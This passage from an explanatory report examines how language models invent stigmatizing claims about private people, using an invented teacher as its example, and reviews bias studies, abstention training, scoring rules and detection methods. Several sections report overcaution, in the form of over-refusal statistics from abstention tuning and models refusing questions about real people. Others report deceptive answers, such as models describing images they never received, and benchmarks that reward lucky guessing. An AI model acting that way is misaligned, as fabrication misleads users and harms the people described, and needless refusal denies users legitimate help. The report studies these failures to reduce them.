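Researchers can also test how one attribute affects judgements about another by giving models medical cases in which the symptoms stay the same and only the description of the patient changes. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases of gut complaints, each in a neutral version and 33 versions that described the patient's background. The odds that the models would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for patients with no description, and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients. If the models recommended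 an assessment for 20% of the neutral patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they recommended one for about 29% of the Black homeless patients.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a larger test by some of the same researchers, using nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. Again, some models recommended mental health assessments because of the patient's background. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, some LGBTQIA+ groups received that recommendation six to seven times as often as other groups.

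Models do not always treat homelessness as a sign of mental illness. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 100 cases of dizziness and found that homeless patients were 7.7 percentage points less likely than neutral ones to get a mental health referral. The label changed the recommendation in both studies, but the direction of the change depended on the complaint or the models. The differences shrank when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that a label has the most influence when the model has little other information, as in the extreme case of Lind's three fragments.

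The newsletter AI-Rx summarizes a test of ten models on 1,000 cases of acute pain. The models rated homeless, Black and LGBTQIA+ patients as being at high risk of addiction, but also recommended more or stronger opioids for them. A doctor who believed the risk rating would normally be more careful with opioids, so these labels seem to have influenced the two judgements separately.

Researchers have studied criminal records less. Bai and colleagues measured associations between race and both guilt and weapons, but these are weak evidence of what a model would add to the biography of someone with a conviction.

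### Fictional patients and real biographies

All these tests use fictional people or whole groups, and most have the model make a judgement. They show that one label can change other judgements when the remaining facts stay the same. It is much less certain whether a model that falsely gives a real person one stigmatized attribute is then more likely to add a second.

The best-known cases don't establish whether one stigmatized attribute leads a model to others. Copilot's false portrait of Martin Bernklau contained three stigmatized attributes, but the model could have copied each from reports of trials he had covered, without relying on a stereotype that links them.

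The 1987 experiment suggests a better test. A researcher could ask a model many times for a biography based on Lind's three fragments, using "support group" in half of the prompts and "back-pain group" in the other half. If the "support group" prompts led to more claims about unreliability, addiction or family conflict, the difference would come from the label. A third version could state that Lind had depression, to show how much the model adds once it has a diagnosis.

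### Why a true correlation isn't enough

Some of the links that models draw are real. Homeless people, for instance, have higher rates of mental illness than the general population, so a defender could say that the models are only using the statistics.

As with the support group, a higher rate can still be a low one. Suppose 2% of people with some condition commit a violent offence in a given period, compared with 1% of everyone else.

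The average may also hide large differences within the group. Let $V$ be a violent offence, $C$ the condition and $H$ heavy drinking. Then

$$P(V \mid C) = P(V \mid C, H)\,P(H \mid C) + P(V \mid C, \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H \mid C)$$

If 20% of people with the condition drink heavily, and 6% of those heavy drinkers and 1% of the rest offend, the group's overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2%. The condition would then be correlated with offending, but the 80% who don't drink heavily would have a 1% risk, the same as people without the condition.

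Details about a person should usually replace the group's average. Sankar and colleagues make a similar point about their vignettes: statistics about a condition may be worth discussing in general but can be inappropriate and stigmatizing when the question is about an individual whose detailed description gives no sign of danger.

Stigma also partly causes some correlations. If employers reject people who have had depression, more of those people will be out of work, and text about them will link depression with unemployment. When a model learns this link and its output warns a recruiter that Lind may be unreliable, that output helps to sustain the correlation.

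The three fragments give few details about Lind that could replace an average. But the average would support at most a statement about a group, such as "some teachers who have had depression leave the profession", and only if Lind belonged to that group, which the fragments don't show.

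## Training models to withhold claims they cannot support

Marta Lind's three fragments don't justify the sentence about her depression, and a model can learn to leave such sentences out. It learns this mostly after pretraining, when developers choose which answers to use as examples and which to reward. Filtering the pretraining text isn't enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), because a filter can't deal with harms that depend on context. The words "support group" are harmless almost everywhere, so removing them from the training text would be a poor way to prevent a bad guess about Lind.

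### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and takes away $c$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$E = p - c(1-p)$$

If wrong answers cost nothing, $E$ equals $p$, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday beats abstaining. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the test can charge $t/(1-t)$ points for an error:

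$$E = p - \frac{t}{1-t}(1-p) = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

At $t = 0.75$, an error loses three points. In the earlier support group example, which used invented numbers, Lind had a 25% chance of having had a depressive episode. Stating that she had one would have an expected score of (0.25 − 0.75)/0.25, or −2, compared with 0 for abstaining. The full story, which had a 5% chance of being true, would score −2.8 on average. Kalai, Vempala, Nachum and Zhang (2025) propose stating the threshold in the test's instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

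The SimpleQA results OpenAI cited in 2025 show the effect of the penalty. In those results, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions.

| Model | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point ($t = 0.5$) | Errors cost 3 points ($t = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
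| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A program that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of the other model. With a three-point penalty, both models score worse than a program that never answers. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious of the two, was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted (22 of 48), far below the 75% needed to break even at that penalty.

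OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't change much while hundreds of other benchmarks still reward lucky guesses. Even when benchmarks penalize errors, the results depend on the size of the penalty. The net score from Artificial Analysis, for example, subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, Claude Fable 5.1's score would fall from 46 to about 2, below that of Gemini 4 Argon, which answered only 13% of the questions correctly but was rarely wrong.

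One weakness of the rule is that it can reward a claim about a person that is probable but unsupported by the fragments. If 90% of people are right-handed, "Lind is right-handed" has an expected score of +0.6 at the 75% threshold, even though the fragments contain nothing about her hands.

It also treats all errors alike, although a false conviction does far more damage than a wrong eye colour. A developer could charge 99 points for errors about stigmatized attributes, which would raise the threshold to 99%. That still rewards the model for correctly telling a recruiter about Lind's illness. If a correct claim earns $b$ points and a wrong one costs $c$, answering pays only when

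$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If $b$ is zero, because revealing a true diagnosis does as much harm as good, no guess short of certainty pays.

### Teaching abstention by example

The simplest way to train abstention is to change the example answers. In *R-Tuning* (2024), Zhang and colleagues first asked a model the questions in its training set. Where the model's answer was right, they added a statement of certainty to the example, and where it was wrong, a statement of uncertainty. Other versions of the method replace the answers to failed questions with "I don't know". The model then learns to produce the target text $y$ for each question $x$ by minimizing the usual loss:

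$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x)$$

The tuned models got better at recognizing questions they couldn't answer, including questions from datasets they hadn't trained on. But the labels are crude because each depends on a single attempt. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, chance determines whether the example trains it to answer or to withhold an answer.

Such training can also make a model decline questions it could answer, which researchers call over-refusal. The model that Cheang and colleagues tuned on unassociated errors refused 82% of the questions that had produced such errors, but also 29.5% of the ones it had previously answered correctly. If it had originally answered 40 of 100 questions correctly and made unassociated errors on the other 60, then after tuning it would give about 28 right answers and 11 wrong ones. Its score would fall by 12 points on a test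 that ignores errors, but rise from −20 to 17 on one that subtracts a point for each error.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess. Someone who writes an example biography of a provincial architect will usually look him up first. If the model has stored nothing about the architect, the example mainly teaches it to answer questions about obscure people with dates and buildings.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained a model on a mix of facts it had already learned and new ones. It learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Stopping the training early prevented most of this increase in errors.

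*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggests how to use the same effect. When a question was unfamiliar, the models' answers shifted towards the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned to answer such questions with confident biographies will therefore tend to write one for Lind, while a model fine-tuned to answer them with "I don't know" will tend to abstain.

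### Preferring the more accurate biography

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues applied it to biographies in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a model write several biographies of the same person and checked each one against Wikipedia, as FActScore does. The biography with the higher share of supported claims became the preferred answer $y_w$, and the other became $y_l$. Training then minimized

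$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy of it from before training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred biography gains probability relative to the other. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

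The trained 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies than the standard chat version of Llama 2. The method shares FActScore's weakness that a model can do better just by writing less.

The method also needs a Wikipedia page. Tian and colleagues tried an alternative that scored each claim by the model's confidence in it, which would work for Lind too. But a model can be confident for bad reasons. GPT-4o was very confident about the net worth of famous people and almost always wrong, and this scoring would have reinforced those answers.

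### Separate rewards for right, wrong and no answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, a fabrication and "I don't know" both get zero. *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) instead gives right answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1.

A common version of this training compares each answer's score with the average score for the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which one is a lucky guess, two are abstentions and five are wrong.

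| Kind of answer | Two rewards (1 or 0), relative to the average | Three rewards (1, 0 or −1), relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Right (one answer) | +0.875 | +1.5 |
| Abstention (two answers) | −0.125 | +0.5 |
| Wrong (five answers) | −0.125 | −0.5 |

If training gives one reward for correct answers and another for everything else, it discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. Giving abstentions their own reward, between those for correct and wrong answers, encourages them. A lucky guess is still reinforced most, so abstaining when unsure scores better than guessing only on average over many samples. If all eight answers sampled for a question are fabrications, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only if the model already abstains occasionally.

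The three-way reward, which scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently, reduced hallucinations by more than a quarter compared with training that rewarded only right answers. Because a wrong answer loses one point, the model scores better on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is low for a claim about someone's health. A model that is rarely right can also learn to abstain on almost everything.

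OpenAI describes a related method for gpt-5-thinking, which rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. Some were coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, some came with tools that didn't work, and others omitted something essential, such as the image a question referred to. The first three rows of the table show how often each model gave a deceptive answer, for instance by describing an image it had never received. The last row shows how often the models abstained when they should have, as measured on AbstentionBench, a set of underspecified or unanswerable questions.

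| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Abstained when it should have | 44% | 53% |

The large improvements came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which is less similar, the newer model still answered nearly half the questions on which it should have abstained. A missing image is also fairly easy to detect. A prompt with Lind's staff list, post and newsletter has no obvious gap, although nothing in it explains why she moved.

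### Rewarding honest probabilities

A model could also answer and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated probability and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. On average the penalty is smallest when $q$ equals the true probability. For an answer with a 25% chance of being right, stating 25% costs 0.19 on average and stating 90% costs 0.61. The trained models were about as accurate as models rewarded only for right answers, and much better calibrated.

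The reward improves the stated probability but doesn't favour silence. If the model states the true probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\right] = p^2$$

A 25% guess therefore earns about 0.06 on average. If abstaining earns nothing, the model scores higher by giving a diagnosis a low probability than by leaving it out. "There is a 25% chance that Lind had depression" may be an honest estimate, but a recruiter could easily remember the illness without the probability.

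Calibration is also an average over many claims. If a model makes a claim with 25% confidence about each person who thanks a support group, and the claim is true for a quarter of them, the model is well calibrated on those claims. The claim can still be false for Lind, whose group was for parents of twins.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography contains many claims, so a single verdict on the whole answer gives a model little guidance. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for the share of claims that evidence supports, the amount of supported detail, and relevance. On average across six tests of long answers, the trained model's hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and its answers became 23% more detailed, so shorter answers can't explain the improvement.

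The balance between accuracy and detail depends on how the developer weights them. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims and $U$ the number of unsupported ones. A simplified reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{S+U} + \lambda \ln(1+S)$$

In the earlier FActScore example, the architect's full biography had four supported claims out of ten, and the shortened version had two out of two. If $\lambda$ is below about 1.2, the shortened version scores higher. Above that, the full biography scores higher despite its six unsupported claims.

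Adding up points for individual claims avoids part of this problem. If a supported claim adds one point and an unsupported one subtracts three, the sentence about Lind's illness, which makes two supported claims and six unsupported ones, scores −16. A sentence containing only her teaching job and her move scores 2, and an empty answer scores 0, so the model does best by stating only the supported claims. But the score still depends on how the grader divides a sentence into claims, because splitting one true statement into three would triple its reward.

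For private individuals, the harder problem is claims that no record confirms or contradicts. If the grader treats these claims as wrong, the model learns to leave out undocumented details, including true ones. If the grader ignores them, the model isn't penalized for inventing a marriage. Treating them as wrong is clearly better for someone asking about Lind, because a missing detail does much less harm than an invented one. It would be too strict for a medical note, where a reasonable inference can be useful.

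Invented people make testing easier and could also provide cleaner training data. But *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found that a model's internal state can reveal whether a name is fake or real. A model trained on invented people might therefore learn to abstain on names that look invented but still write a life story for Lind if she were real.

### Abstaining on the right questions

A developer can make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions wrong if it had to answer them all, and it abstains on 40. If it abstains only on questions it would get wrong, it gives 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If it abstains on the same number at random, it gives 24 right answers and 36 wrong ones on average.

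Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measure the difference with a Refusal Index. For each question $i$, let $r_i$ be the probability that the model abstains and $w_i$ the probability that it would be wrong. The index is the rank correlation

$$\text{RI} = \text{Corr}(\text{Rank}(r_i), \text{Rank}(w_i))$$

A value of 1 would mean that the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 would mean no relationship between abstaining and being wrong.

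Estimating these probabilities directly would take many answers to every question. Pan and colleagues instead run a test once with abstention allowed, then require answers to the questions on which the model abstained. This gives four counts, since each question drew an abstention or an answer and the model's answer is right or wrong. Assuming that the two underlying tendencies follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, they find the correlation $\rho$ that makes the counts most likely and convert it to a rank correlation:

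$$\text{RI} = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

Across models, the result agreed well with a more expensive measure based on 100 samples per question, with a correlation of 0.85.

They then used four prompts, each encouraging more caution than the last. The table shows how much each measure changed from the least to the most cautious run, averaged across five open models and given as a share of that measure's average value.

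| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of questions on which the model abstained | +98% |
| Share of all questions answered correctly | −80% |
| Share of attempted answers that were correct | +49% |
| Refusal Index | +7% |

The cautious prompts reduced errors mostly by making the models answer less often, so many correct answers were lost too. The Refusal Index barely changed on average, although it fell 19% in one model and rose 42% in another. Telling a chatbot to be careful about Lind would probably make it say less about her, but do little to help it choose what to leave out.

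Across the 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and size was not strongly related to it. The two Claude models scored highest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower than their accuracy would predict. Pan and colleagues see this as a sign that developers' training methods matter more than scale. The study compares finished models, so it can't isolate which part of the training made the difference. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025.

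The results that bear most directly on Lind concern documents in the prompt.

| What the model has to work with | Average Refusal Index, five open models |
|---|---|
| Its own memory of Wikipedia facts | 0.48 |
| A misleading document | 0.56 |
| Documents that contradict each other | 0.24 |
| A document without the answer | 0.32 |

The questions behind the last two rows have no correct answer, so Pan and colleagues mixed them with an equal number of ordinary Wikipedia questions. The low scores suggest that the models often abstained no more on the unanswerable questions than on the ordinary ones. Mistral Large was an exception, scoring 0.52 when the document lacked the answer and 0.50 when answering from memory.

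A question about why Lind moved belongs in the last row, because the user has supplied text about her that doesn't contain the reason. A model could therefore be good at abstaining when it gets only a name and much worse at it once it has three fragments.

### Inferences that a model should decline

All these methods reward or penalize an answer based on whether it is correct. OpenAI has also trained models to decline to make inferences that their input can't justify, even if they are likely to be true.

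The GPT-4o system card distinguishes two kinds of claims about speakers in voice conversations. An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that the audio alone couldn't establish, such as the speaker's race, occupation, religion, personality, intelligence or criminal history. Sensitive trait attribution concerns traits that the audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to hedge when asked about sensitive traits. If asked about a speaker's accent, for example, the model should answer that they sound British based on the audio.

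The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. That figure combines refusals and hedged answers, so it doesn't show which improved. The card gives examples of the desired behaviour but not the number of training examples or the exact reward. Its list of ungrounded inferences, which isn't meant to be complete, doesn't mention illness.

The distinction is useful for Lind because the model has to check what the evidence can show before it considers how likely the conclusion is. A guess about her handedness would pass a 75% threshold but would still be ungrounded in her fragments. The hedge also includes the evidence, so it is better than a bare "probably". "The post thanks a support group but doesn't say what kind" follows the same pattern and doesn't suggest an illness.

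In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI applied the idea to images and widened the definition to inferences that the user's image or text doesn't justify. Its examples are questions about a photo, such as which person is more dangerous or what job a woman has. The table shows how often the models correctly refused ordinary requests and adversarial ones designed to get around the training.

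| Model | Ordinary requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 81% |
| o3 | 99% | 92% |

A model can be good at refusing ungrounded inferences and still do badly on factual questions. In the same card, o3 and o4-mini hallucinated far more often than o1 on PersonQA, although they were at least about as good as o1 at refusing ordinary ungrounded inferences. The two tests measure different things, so training on one could still help with the other.

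A model can also volunteer an inference that the user didn't request. "What illness made Lind stop teaching?" resembles the questions that OpenAI trained its models to refuse. "Who is Marta Lind?" doesn't, and refusing it entirely would be excessive because the staff list answers part of it. But the model might add an unsupported diagnosis to its answer, and a model trained only to recognize suspicious requests could miss it.

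A model that reacts to how a request is worded can also refuse harmless ones. OpenAI's standard test includes innocent requests that mention dangerous subjects, such as a request to translate a sentence about building a bomb. On this test, o3 avoided over-refusal 84% of the time and o4-mini 81%. These requests concern safety rules rather than facts about people, but a similar mistake could make a chatbot refuse to summarize Lind's own account of an illness.

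OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", an approach that might suit biographies better. The training is based on whether the output is safe, rather than on classifying the user's intent. OpenAI reports fewer severe failures and more helpful answers than with refusal-based training. It developed the method mainly for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be fine but detailed instructions may not. For Lind, the equivalent would be an answer that gives her job from the 2019 list and leaves out the diagnosis.

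More recent reporting gives little information about progress on ungrounded inference. The vision section of the GPT-5.6 card tests whether the model produces disallowed content in response to images, and the hallucination section uses conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Neither tests for ungrounded inferences about people.

### What the published rules ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents set goals for training and help outsiders recognize when a model falls short.

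OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Under this value, a model should be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version of the Model Spec stated more explicitly that it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

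Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October revision's highest-priority rules put more weight than before on not exposing private information and less on preventing physical harm, a change he dislikes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already committed to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". That wording fits users better than it fits Lind, who may never have used the chatbot that describes her.

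A rule against exposing private information also doesn't fit a false diagnosis well, because the model would be inventing information about Lind, not revealing it. The honesty rule fits better, since the model would be stating something it has no basis for. The value of care may help too, because Newsroom America describes it as attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, which could include the people an answer is about.

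The new Spec also has a section on memories and earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, a model should use what it has learned about a user without overgeneralizing from it or revealing private details. Under that rule, a question about helping a depressed colleague wouldn't justify storing a note that the user has depression.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. This request also applies to over-refusal, because a model that hedges on Lind's job, which the staff list supports, misstates its confidence too. The constitution lists individual privacy among the values Claude should weigh against others. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's reliance on rules of action. Rules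 are easier to test, but judgement may work better in a case such as Lind's, where each fragment is harmless alone and combining them causes the harm.

Neither document shows how a model actually behaves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

The GPT-5.6 card has one measurement that comes close to the honesty rule. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 each write a new final reply to ordinary past ChatGPT conversations, then used another model to label the replies. Sol's rate of concealing uncertainty was about 10% lower than GPT-5.5's in relative terms, but OpenAI didn't correct for the number of behaviours it compared, so the difference could be partly chance. The labelling model apparently also flagged more fabricated facts in Sol's replies. OpenAI considers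 this a low risk because the overall rate is very low and the labelling model is less precise for that category.

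## Checking and removing claims while the answer is written

Even a well-trained model will sometimes write that Marta Lind had a depressive episode. A developer can add a check that catches the claim before the user reads it. The check might compare several answers to the same question, examine the model's internal activity, remove claims with low scores, or require a source passage for each claim. Most of these methods don't change the model's weights, so they also work on a model that has already been trained.

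### Agreement across several answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Any one of them alone would have looked like a fact, but the disagreement showed that the model was guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of disagreement into a score.

Their program has a model answer the same question about ten times, changing only the random seed. A second model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Lind was born in Malmö" and "Malmö is Lind's birthplace" count as one. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

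$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The score is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if ten answers all differ. Kalai's three birthdays score ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three answers. (A more exact version weights each answer by its probability, but many commercial models don't report those probabilities.)

Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to catch arbitrary errors, meaning those where another random seed would have produced a different answer. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed from the exact wording, which treats a rephrasing as a disagreement, reached 0.69.

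Biographies need more steps, because one version may begin with the family and the next with the career. The program splits a biography into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. It then draws three new answers to each question and computes the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Farquhar and colleagues ran a small test on 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else online. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The method takes a lot of computation. With two questions per claim, a biography of 30 claims needs 180 extra answers (30 × 2 × 3), and a model must then compare their meanings.

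The method suits inventions that have many equally plausible alternatives. If a model makes up a husband for Lind, he will probably have a different name next time. A stereotype has fewer alternatives. Suppose that nine of ten answers to "Why did Lind leave teaching?" blame depression and one blames burnout:

$$SE = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

This is close to the bottom of the scale, so a check that rejects claims above 1.0 would let the diagnosis through, even though its probability given the evidence is only 25% in the invented figures used earlier. Drawing a thousand answers wouldn't help if 900 of them gave depression as the explanation. Agreement measures how strongly the prompt pushes the model towards one explanation, and that push can be much stronger than the support the prompt provides. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model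 is systematically wrong.

The reconstructed questions can make this worse. "Why did Lind leave teaching?" assumes that she left, so that unsupported claim never gets tested. A neutral question, such as "What did Lind do after 2019?", would be fairer, especially if the prompt allowed the answer "the sources don't say".

Agreement between answers also can't distinguish between people who share a name. If a search has put another Marta Lind's drink-driving conviction into the prompt, all ten answers may repeat it, which would make the entropy zero.

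### Probes that flag invented details

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as its input. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token while the model writes. Their simplest version is

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the internal state at token $i$ in a late layer, and training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. The result $p_i$ estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity, such as a name, a date or a citation. Each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

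To get training labels, Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers, including biographies of famous people, and had Claude Sonnet 4 look up each entity on the web. They counted an entity as invented if the search contradicted it or found too little information. Under that rule, a true but undocumented detail about Lind would count as invented. In a test, the labelling system found 81% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

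The table shows results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The "adapters" are small sets of extra weights trained together with the probe.

| Method | AUROC | Invented entities caught when 10% of real ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

Suppose a biography contains 20 real entities and 10 invented ones. At these rates, the best probe would flag about seven of the invented entities and two of the real ones. Removing everything it flagged would leave 18 real entities and three invented ones, so the invented share would fall from 33% to 14%.

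Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its internal states anyway. Obeso and colleagues used probes to make Llama abstain on SimpleQA questions whenever any token scored above a threshold. But reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they concluded that the probes weren't reliable enough for production use.

Later work extends the approach. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better detection with nonlinear probes, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) adds probes that check whether a model has properly corrected or retracted an invented entity.

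The bigger difficulty for Lind is that many false claims contain no invented entity. Obeso and colleagues point out that such claims assert a false relation between real things, which leaves no single name or date to flag. For example, "After a depressive episode Lind left teaching and moved home to recover" contains no made-up name or date. The probes did sometimes flag whole phrases, such as an invented "at his residence in San Diego" in a legal text, so one might flag "depressive episode" too, but nobody seems to have tested this. A namesake's real conviction would be even harder to catch, because the model would be copying it from a document, and Obeso and colleagues didn't train the probes to compare an answer with supplied text.

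### Refusing when a name is unfamiliar

A probe can also run before the model writes anything. A familiarity gate uses the model's internal state at the end of the question to determine whether the model should answer, search the web or abstain.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this in Polish on 1,200 real athletes, writers, musicians and cities, all with Polish Wikipedia articles, and 240 invented names. The table gives AUROCs for the probe and for semantic entropy computed from five answers, using the largest model from each of four families.

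| Model | Real or invented name: probe | Real or invented name: entropy | Wrong answer: probe | Wrong answer: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The probe was clearly better at recognizing invented names. Entropy predicted wrong answers more consistently, though two of the probe's figures in that column mean little. Gemma's figure was 0.41 because the judge usually counted refusals as correct, and Qwen gave mostly correct answers about only seven of 240 real entities.

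The probe needs only one pass through the question, while calculating entropy requires five complete answers and an outside model to group them. The probe can therefore trigger a web search for an unfamiliar name before the model has invented anything.

Three of the four models needed such a gate. Bielik, Qwen and PLLuM never refused in 1,600 answers each, although their internal states differed between real and invented names. Gemma refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities.

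Brzezinka also controlled Gemma's refusals by shifting its internal state along a familiarity direction. A shift towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. The opposite shift lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and Gemma then made up fluent biographies for them. Like the earlier steering experiments, this doesn't show whether the natural signal causes abstention. For a developer, a gate with an adjustable threshold is more useful than a strong shift, which also makes the model refuse to discuss well-known people.

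Lind might get through the gate because "Marta Lind" looks like a real name. A simple program using only letter sequences separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.79, so part of the probe's success may come from what the names look like. A better-known namesake would also make the name familiar. In Gemma and Qwen, the probe's score hardly varied with how often people viewed an entity's page, so it indicated whether a name exists more than how much the model knows.

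A gate also makes one decision for the whole question. If it blocks a question about Lind's three fragments, the user doesn't get the information from the staff list. If it lets the question through, nothing checks the diagnosis.

### Removing low-scoring claims with a guarantee

Entropy and probes both produce a score, and someone has to decide how low a score is too low. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) set this cut-off using biographies that people have already checked, a method called conformal filtering.

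Suppose a model has written a biography of a provincial architect, and each claim has a confidence score, such as the share of other sampled biographies that contain the same claim.

| Claim about the architect | Score | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| He was an architect | 0.95 | True |
| He worked in the province | 0.90 | True |
| He designed the town hall | 0.70 | False |
| He studied in the capital | 0.55 | True |
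| He died in 1931 | 0.20 | False |

The filter removes every claim that scores at or below a threshold. The lowest threshold that leaves only true claims here is 0.70, which also removes the true claim about his studies. For a biography without errors, that threshold would be 0.

The developer finds this threshold for each of $n$ checked biographies and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of filtered biographies with an error, the developer picks the threshold at position

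$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For 99 biographies and a 90% target, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the developer takes the 90th smallest threshold. If that threshold is 0.82, then in each future biography the program removes every claim that scores 0.82 or less.

To see why this works, suppose a hundredth biography comes from the same source as the other 99. Its lowest safe threshold is not yet known, but it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the thresholds. For 90 of the 100 possible ranks, it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, so the filter leaves no false claims.

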